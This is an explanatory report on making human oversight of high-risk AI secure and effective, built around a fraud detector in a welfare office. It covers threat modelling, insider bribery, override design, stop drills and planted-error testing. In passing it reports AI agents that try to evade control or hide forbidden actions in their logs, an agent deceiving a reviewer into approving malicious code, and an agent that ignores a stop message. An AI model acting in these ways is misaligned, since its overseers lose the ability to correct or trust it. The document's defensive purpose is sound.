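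A caseworker can correct the fraud detector only if she has a login that lets her close investigations, and anyone who steals that login can close them too. The office may have accepted a less accurate detector because she was there to check it. If so, an attacker who locks her out removes a safeguard that the rest of the design depends on. Ditz and colleagues consider attacks by criminals who want a ransom, foreign governments, and AI agents that try to evade control. They argue that oversight has to be secure as well as effective, not that overseers should be removed.

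### Who sends what to whom

Ditz and colleagues use threat modelling, in which analysts map a system and then work through what an attacker could do to each part. They treat oversight as if it were a computer application, with people among its components.

The map has six parties. Users give the AI system inputs and receive its outputs. Overseers watch the system and intervene, using oversight software that processes the system's data and supports their decisions. Superiors manage the overseers, and an external advisory board issues guidelines to them. The map has five privilege boundaries, one wherever information passes between parties with different rights, including the right to intervene.

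| Boundary | What crosses it | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Users and AI system | Inputs and outputs | Claim forms go in and scores come out |
| Users and overseers | Feedback and reports | A claimant phones to dispute a letter |
| AI system and overseers | Operating data one way, interventions the other | The caseworker sees a score of 91 and cancels the investigation |
| Overseers and superiors | Reports up, instructions down | A manager tells her to clear the backlog by Friday |
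| Overseers and advisory board | Guidelines | An ethics board advises when to override a score |

The overseers and their software have the same rights, so there is no boundary between them. That is a questionable choice for the welfare office, where the caseworker learns about the detector almost entirely from her screen. An intruder who changed what the screen shows could mislead her without tampering with the detector.

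Security checks at the boundary with superiors can expose a stranger posing as a manager, but Robodebt's managers were genuine and would have passed every check.

One person can also hold two roles. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where doctors both use an AI system to diagnose patients and oversee it. A doctor who reports that the system was wrong may have to admit having accepted its answer. The caseworker is in the same position whenever she reviews a claim she approved earlier. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, so that no one is the only check on their own work.

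### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of attack. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each kind with a property that protects against it. The table applies the checklist to the welfare office and lists the conditions that Ditz and colleagues consider at risk.

| Threat | Example | Condition damaged | Protective property |
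|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | A stranger uses the caseworker's password to close a case | Self-control | Authentication |
| Tampering: changing data or software without permission | An intruder alters the figures on her dashboard | Epistemic access | Integrity |
| Repudiation: being able to deny an action | A bribed caseworker closes a case and deletes the log entry | Fitting intentions | Non-repudiation, which ties each action to a person |
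| Information disclosure: seeing data without permission | A fraudster learns that scores up to 80 pass without review | None directly | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | A flood of traffic takes down the dashboard | Epistemic access and causal power | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | The detector gains the power to reopen cases she has closed | Causal power | Authorisation |

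Some of these pairings are debatable. Ditz and colleagues link spoofing to self-control because the system records the thief's actions as the overseer's own. But the caseworker still controls her own actions, so the problem seems to be that the office can no longer tell who made the decision.

Information disclosure can also do more damage than the table suggests. A fraudster who knows the threshold can adjust a claim until it scores 79, and the caseworker will never see it. This reduces her epistemic access even though nobody has tampered with her screen.

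Bribery fits awkwardly into a classification scheme designed for software. It is classed as repudiation because a bribed overseer might hide what she did, but the harm begins when she accepts the money. If she uses her own login and leaves the log intact, every technical control will have worked despite the bribe. Coercion is also classed as repudiation, though it damages the overseer's self-control, because someone else then decides what she does.

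Elevation of privilege may be the hardest threat to notice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. If the detector silently reverses a caseworker's cancellations, her ability to cancel is a pseudo-option, and she may learn of it only when a claimant calls to complain.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) looks at attacks on the overseer's judgement rather than her equipment. It points out that, without defeating any technical control, attackers can influence what people see, when they see it and how it is framed. For instance, attackers might act while staff are already overloaded with alerts.

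### What the checklist cannot measure

STRIDE makes analysts consider every party and every flow of data, including those that seem unlikely to interest an attacker, but it does not estimate which attacks are likely. In the eye clinic, Ditz and colleagues list both a patient who wears special contact lenses to fool the scanner and an email that tricks a doctor into revealing a password. The email is surely the more common danger, but the list does not give it more weight. Ditz and colleagues accept that an organisation must still estimate how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do. They also leave testing how well the protections work to later research.

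A systematic method does not guarantee a complete list of threats either. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system over three successive years. In the first two years, the average team among ten spent 25 hours, found about 21 real threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The best team missed two and the worst missed 52. The students did not find the method difficult, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

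Professionals might do better than students, but the students' weakest categories matter a good deal for oversight. They reported about as many incorrect repudiation threats as correct ones, and they missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. An office that asks its IT department for a STRIDE analysis should therefore involve someone who knows how caseworkers spend their day.

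### Attacks on people and channels

The clearest evidence of real attacks concerns corrupt insiders in benefit offices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Employee and Co-Conspirator Sentenced for Stealing Unemployment Insurance Benefits* describes a Michigan examiner whose job was to check that unemployment claims were legitimate. She improperly closed fraud-prevention triggers on claims in other people's names, uploaded false documents and paid at least one colleague to alter claims for her. The state lost more than $250,000, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 42 months in prison. According to the department, another Michigan examiner admitted taking bribes to process fraudulent claims, which cost the state about $1.5 million.

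Whether AI raised those triggers makes little difference, because the first examiner had the same power to dismiss a warning as the welfare office's caseworker. These cases show how much damage a corrupt reviewer can do, but not how common such reviewers are, since only those whom investigators catch reach court.

Attackers have also cut overseers off from equipment they were supposed to control. On 29 December 2025, a destructive attack hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, found that grid operators lost contact with the sites, which continued to generate electricity. The US agency CISA called this a "loss of view and control" in an alert quoted by CyberScoop. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operators lost both epistemic access and causal power.

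The electricity supply remained stable, and the equipment was ordinary industrial machinery rather than AI, but the attack shows that a system can keep running after people can no longer oversee it. The same would be true of the fraud detector if its dashboard failed but investigations still opened automatically.

In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant, by a route that involved a private mobile network. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, a grid operator managed this network to communicate with its own systems. This is probably the closest real parallel to Ditz and colleagues' argument, since the attack involved a link that served the operator.

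There is less evidence of attempts to deceive reviewers into approving an AI system's actions. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to deceive a human reviewer into approving malicious code, but the reviewer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

An accidental overload of remote staff in San Francisco gives some idea of what deliberate flooding could do. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars met thousands of dark traffic lights and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

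None of these cases is a proven attack on people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system. An office deciding what to protect first therefore has to rely on evidence from related fields, which suggests guarding first against insiders and the loss of the oversight channel.

### Commands, channels and logs

Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, intrusion detection, staff training and independent security tests, among other measures, and call their list a minimum. In the welfare office, the detector should act on a command only if it can verify that an authorised person sent it. The checks can be stricter for commands that could do more harm. If benefit payments continue while the detector is off, a false stop command means that staff have to select cases by hand for a day. A false command to lower the threshold from 80 to 40 could send letters to thousands of innocent people. So the office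 might let any caseworker on duty stop the detector, but require a second approval to restart it or change the threshold.

The office also needs a way to monitor the detector that is independent of it. The mail room could count the investigation letters it sends each day. If the dashboard shows 40 new investigations but the mail room has sent 90 letters, a clerk can see that something is wrong without understanding the model. The mail room should send its count by a separate route that cannot carry commands back to the detector, so that an intruder who reaches the mail room's computer cannot control the scores.

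Logs need similar separation. In Poland, the attackers reset the devices that controlled remote access to the farms, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. The welfare office should immediately copy each log entry to a machine that neither the detector nor the caseworkers can alter. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI system with access to its own log files could hide forbidden actions, which is a good reason to make the log append-only.

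Offices need to decide what happens to flagged cases when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose a caseworker can review 40 suspicious claims a day and 30 normally arrive. On Monday, someone causes the system to flag 200 extra claims. If the system automatically sends letters opening investigations after two days, she will have read at most 80 of Monday's 230 claims, and letters for the other 150 will go out without review. If investigations wait for her approval, no letter goes out without review, but she needs about four weeks to clear the backlog. The office could combine the two approaches by suspending automatic letters whenever the queue exceeds what staff can read in two days.

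### Bribery, threats and drills

Two-person approval makes bribery harder, but it can fail, as the case of the Michigan examiner's paid colleague shows. Suppose each of 20 colleagues has a 1% chance of being willing to take a bribe. If software picks the second approver at random, a corrupt caseworker has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If she can choose the approver herself, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 would agree, although anyone she approaches might report her to management.

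A second approval for every closed case would take too much time, and each of the Michigan examiner's closures may have looked routine. Random rechecks take less time. If a caseworker wrongly closes 50 cases in a year and another team re-examines a random 5% of all closures, there is a 92% chance that the team will see at least one of those 50. It must then recognise the fraud, so it should contact the claimant or employer rather than rely on documents the caseworker could have uploaded.

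Staff also need protection from people who want to influence them. Ditz and colleagues recommend rules on conflicts of interest, a clear procedure for reporting threats and secure channels for whistleblowers. Those channels should bypass the caseworker's manager, since the pressure may come from the manager. Assigning cases at random and leaving reviewers' names off letters would make it harder to find the right person to bribe or threaten. But claimants need to speak to somebody who can answer for the decision, so the office could have them speak to an appeals officer who did not make the decision.

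Good working conditions also help, up to a point. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have appropriate intentions, but that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions. A caseworker who finds her job worthwhile is presumably harder to bribe, but a better interface will not deter someone who took the job in order to steal.

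Ditz and colleagues suggest simulated phishing emails and role play as drills. In a role play, a coworker might phone a caseworker, claim to be the director and demand that she close a case immediately. She should refuse and call the director back on a known number. The drill should also record whether she reported the call, because an early report can warn everyone else before the caller tries another person. Managers should not punish those who fail, or staff will learn not to report real calls.

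## How to build and test a working override

An office's controls can be secure against intruders and still fail when somebody needs them. An override can take effect before an action, while it is on hold, or after it. The right timing depends mostly on how long people have before the harm becomes permanent.

| Override | In the welfare office | When it fits | How well evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
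| Approval before an action | No investigation opens until the caseworker agrees | Harm is hard to undo and there is time to read the file | Mixed: most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Letters wait two days before they go out | Harm begins at a known moment and somebody watches the queue | Sound arithmetic, few tests |
| Reversal afterwards | The office repays a benefit it wrongly withheld | Repayment or correction undoes nearly all the harm | Good for single cases, but Robodebt continued despite many successful appeals |
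| Stop to a safe state | The detector goes off and payments continue | Errors are spreading | Accident reports show that stops can fail under stress, as on the 737 MAX |
| Return to manual work | Staff select cases by hand | The system will be off for days | Plausible, but skills may fade without practice |

Most systems need several of these. Reversal in particular takes preparation, because the office must keep the old record to restore it. Reversal also can't undo some harms, such as an eviction that happened before the office repaid a benefit.

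### Why stopping can be dangerous

The AI Act requires a stop control that halts a high-risk system in a safe state, but for some machines halting everything is the most dangerous option. Suppose an AI system adjusts the pressure and oxygen of a ventilator that breathes for an unconscious patient. A button that cut the power could kill the patient within minutes. The button should stop only the AI's adjustments, leave the ventilator running on fixed settings that a clinician chose, and sound an alarm that brings someone to the bedside. Those settings may be hours old, so they are safe only until the patient's condition changes.

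A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a crash. A safer stop means slowing down, signalling and pulling over. A car that slows evenly from 110 km/h to a stop in 15 seconds travels about 230 metres, and it has to be steered all the way to the hard shoulder. If the overseer is stopping the car because its driving software has failed, the car needs a simpler backup that can pull it over without relying on that software.

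An AI agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, as Summer Yue found when hers kept deleting email. Revoking the agent's access to files and payments works whether or not it complies. Designers should also arrange the agent's steps so that stopping it midway does no damage. For example, an agent that moves records should copy them, check the copies and only then delete the originals.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism to deactivate it immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the work it was doing. For the welfare office, the plan would cover who selects cases by hand on the first morning after a shutdown, which list they use, and how many cases they can manage.

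### Choosing a loop arrangement

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume, because harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. That is good advice for decisions to suspend a benefit. But if an office handled 10,000 cases a day and could not pay for the 500 staff hours needed to review them, its staff would approve cases without reviewing them.

The guide's insulin pump example has a similar problem. In it, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient administers it. But many pumps now on sale adjust the dose about every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so no doctor could approve each change. The doctor can instead set a maximum dose, have the pump raise an alarm at dangerous readings, and review the week's record.

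The designer therefore has to consider not only the stakes but also whether people can undo the harm, how fast it occurs and how many decisions there are.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Time to step in | Volume | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a benefit | Rent goes unpaid | Days, if the system waits | A few a day | In the loop |
| Open an investigation | Distress, though the office can cancel it | Two days | Dozens a day | In the loop, or on the loop with a delay |
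| Sort letters by topic | A letter arrives a day late | Days | Thousands a day | Over the loop, with sampled checks |
| Brake for a pedestrian | Somebody may die | About a second | Rare | Automatic, with people testing it beforehand |

These choices are based on time calculations and accident reports, not on trials comparing arrangements for the same task. An office should treat them as a starting point and change them if its own tests go badly.

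### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

Suppose an AI agent sends a caseworker 200 approval requests a day and she has 20 minutes for them, which gives her six seconds each. If 150 of the requests are to read files the agent is allowed to read, the office can approve them in advance. If software can check another 40 against a fixed rule, such as whether a form is complete, she is left with ten requests and two minutes for each.

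Mitchell and colleagues recommend both steps, and also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. A batch lets the caseworker see how related actions fit together, but the caseworker can miss one harmful change among 50 harmless ones, so the office should keep payments and deletions out of batches. For the few high-stakes decisions, they suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Most of these ideas come from older research on automation and decision-making, and their effect on people who oversee agents is largely unmeasured.

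*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a small study that illustrates what happens without such selection. Four groups of three people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded which approaches participants preferred but did not measure which caught the most errors.

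Sending uncertain cases to people has better support, from the arithmetic of review and the knee-scan simulation. But the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it can't handle. Someone has to build in that handover, for example by making a welfare system pass a case to a caseworker whenever a claimant's declared income conflicts with the official record.

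A system can also be wrong when its confidence score is high, so the caseworker should spend some of her time on cases chosen at random. If she can read 40 files a day, she might take the 30 with the most uncertain results and 10 random ones. After 20 working days, she will have read 200 random files. If she judges them all correctly and finds no system errors, the office can be 95% confident that the system's error rate among the files sampled from is below 1.5%.

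The EDPS points out that sampling often finds errors only after they have done harm, and does not help people whose cases are outside the sample. It recommends representative samples and closer checking where risk is high or confidence is low. For a decision like suspending a benefit, sampling cannot replace approval.

### Three layers of oversight

The three layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe differ in what people watch and what they can change.

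| Layer | In a hospital | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report | A caseworker cancels one investigation |
| Systemic | A developer notices over many scans that the model is drifting, and retrains it | An analyst finds that the detector misjudges seasonal workers |
| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining | A legal officer finds a breach of the rules and orders the office to stop using the score |

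People at each layer need a way to report problems to the other layers. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same false alarm should be able to flag it to people who can change the model or limit its use to certain patients.

Gaube and colleagues list questions to ask about each layer: whether the overseer has the right information in time, can notice it among everything else, interprets it correctly, is able to act, and can practically do so at that moment. If an analyst finds the error about seasonal workers but has to wait six months for the provider to retrain the model, the correction isn't practical when it is needed. The office needs an interim measure, such as hiding those workers' scores.

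The paper applies a template based on this framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is good evidence that the template can expose gaps on paper, but no one has yet shown that it reduces harm.

### What the organisation has to provide

The hiring example is a reason to name one person for each duty, with a deputy for absences. If the duty is written as "the team monitors the dashboard," everyone can assume that somebody else is looking.

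The named person must be able to override without being punished for it. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally change the category an algorithm assigned, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. This case and Robodebt are strong case evidence that managers can make an override useless, although no experiment has measured how much protection from penalties helps. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit from the output she approves. For example, a caseworker whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a reason not to reopen one.

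Time per case is simple to set, but it can easily shrink. An office can time experienced staff on a varied set of files, use the result to set a maximum daily workload, and reduce the number of automated cases when staff are absent. The mathematical argument for this is strong, but extra minutes bring diminishing returns and do not stop staff from deferring to the score.

The evidence partly supports rotating staff between tasks. Experiments on vigilance show that breaks restore attention, but moving a caseworker from one screen of scores to another may not rest her. She would probably benefit more from alternating between monitoring and interviewing claimants.

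Regular practice without the system may help caseworkers keep their skills. The office could hide the detector's score on a random 5% of claims and have caseworkers assess them from the file alone, which would also show how accurate they are without it. Evidence that such practice preserves skill over several years is still missing. Training should also include real examples of the system's failures, since the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

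### Testing with planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether overseers catch them. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 71% to 87%. This interval narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows.

| Planted errors | Caught | Range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
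| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

An office that needs its overseers to detect at least 80% of errors should not accept a test result of 80 out of 100. They would have to catch 88 before the whole range of plausible detection rates lay above 80%. If 20 caseworkers share the 100 errors, each sees only five, which is far too few to rank the caseworkers.

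The test must include correct cases too, because a caseworker who overrides everything would catch every planted error. Suppose the team also overturns 8 of 400 correct decisions. The true rate of wrongful overrides then lies between 1.0% and 3.9%. If the detector is wrong 1% of the time and the team catches 80% of its errors, review adds as many errors as it removes when the wrongful override rate is about 0.8%. Even the low end of the team's range is above that rate, so the team would add more errors than it removed despite catching most of the detector's errors.

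The result also depends on which errors the office plants. Easy errors make the team look better than it is, so the office should use mistakes the system has made and report the results separately for each type. Some tests should falsify the source data as well as the score. For example, adding a false second job to the income record tests whether a caseworker ever checks anything outside her screen.

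AESIA calls this method "forced error" and would allow it only in a test environment, since a planted error in live work could cause a real one. Airports use it during live screening, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether they noticed. Missing one endangers nobody because the threat isn't in the bag. The welfare office could do something similar with invented claimants whose letters the mail system is set to discard, but it should never plant a false score on a real person's claim. A separate test environment is safer, though staff who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual.

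The evidence supports planted errors more as a way to measure inattention than as a way to cure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving staff a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. They also acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff, and that people may learn to catch planted errors without overseeing any better. Reporting results only by team would reduce both problems.

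### Stop drills and other measures

A drill tests whether people can stop the whole system, including parts they may overlook until an emergency. Suppose a tester doubles the usual number of high scores shown on a test copy's dashboard. The caseworker notices at minute 50, gets permission at minute 75 and presses stop at minute 80, but the mail room's queue keeps printing until minute 110. The time to halt is 110 minutes because claimants are affected until the letters stop. At 60 letters an hour, 110 letters would have gone out.

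Some drills should be held on a Friday evening or while the usual manager is away, because the slowest result matters more than the average. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The case for drills comes mainly from accidents. For example, Summer Yue might have learned from a single rehearsal that she could not use her phone to stop her agent.

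Between tests, the office can track the share of overrides that were right. A second person who has not seen the first decision rechecks a sample of overrides against outside evidence, such as an employer's records. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day, only 23% of overrides were right. But a caseworker can reach 100% by overriding just one obvious error a month, so this figure means little without the detection rate.

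How often reviewers agree with the system is a less informative measure. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rates. It is a more useful warning when review times fall while the approval rate stays constant, or when a reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise.

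If two reviewers check the same files separately, their results can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. This assumes that they miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same kinds of error, the real number is higher.

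### Utah's acne prescriptions

Staged autonomy means that a system starts under close supervision and is supervised less as it completes more work. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

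Oversight moves from "in the loop" to something close to "over the loop." The thresholds' ability to detect errors depends on how common those errors are.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one among 100 patients | Chance of at least one among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The first stage therefore tests well for frequent errors but poorly for rare ones. If the physician finds no errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. A physician who catches 60% of errors would have only a 45% chance of finding any among the first 100 patients if the true rate were 1%.

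The thresholds also depend only on the number of patients, regardless of who they are. A group that makes up 2% of patients would contribute about two of the first 100, with a 13% chance of contributing none. A reaction that appears after a month may come too late to affect the decision to loosen oversight.

Weekly samples can detect a large change but not a small one. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the physician would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. At the old rate of 1%, the chance is 18%, so one error does not prove that anything has changed. A cautious design would return the system to the first stage after every major update, and also whenever errors reached a number set in advance.

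Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, counts reviews by drug class instead. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class, and then about 10% at random. Counting this way prevents easy renewals in one class from reducing review in another. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected in May that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)).

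That objection is stronger for powerful drugs than for acne creams, since most of the creams' side effects end when the patient stops using them. The acne pilot has protections beyond the thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. The agreement also requires safeguards against data leaks and, where applicable, checks that nobody has altered the software or its data. A physician who reviews prescriptions relies on those checks, because an altered patient record could make a bad prescription look sensible.

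### When nobody can oversee the system

Tests sometimes show that oversight does not work. For example, reviewers may miss most of the planted errors, or halting the system may take two hours when harm occurs within ten minutes. Telling people to try harder is unlikely to close gaps of that size.

The office can narrow the system's powers. A detector that only suggests files for a caseworker to read can do less harm than one that opens investigations, and an agent that can draft payments but not send them cannot empty an account. This is among the best-supported measures because it does not depend on anyone's attention. The office still has to check that the narrower system has no other way to take the same action.

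Automatic limits help where the system must act by itself. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need such limits in place before deployment. The number of wrong actions before a halt can't exceed the system's rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to halt. A detector that sends 60 letters an hour and takes 110 minutes to stop can send up to 110 wrong letters. With a cap of ten an hour, it can send about 18. A cap limits the damage but doesn't make any single letter more likely to be right, so claimants still need a way to challenge the decision.

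If narrower powers and limits still leave a serious risk, the organisation should not deploy the system. The EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers had assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. A welfare office whose fraud detector remains too risky to deploy can have caseworkers check a random selection of claims by hand. They may find less fraud per hour, but each caseworker will know why she is checking a claim, and the results will show how common fraud is among all claimants, including those the detector would never have flagged.
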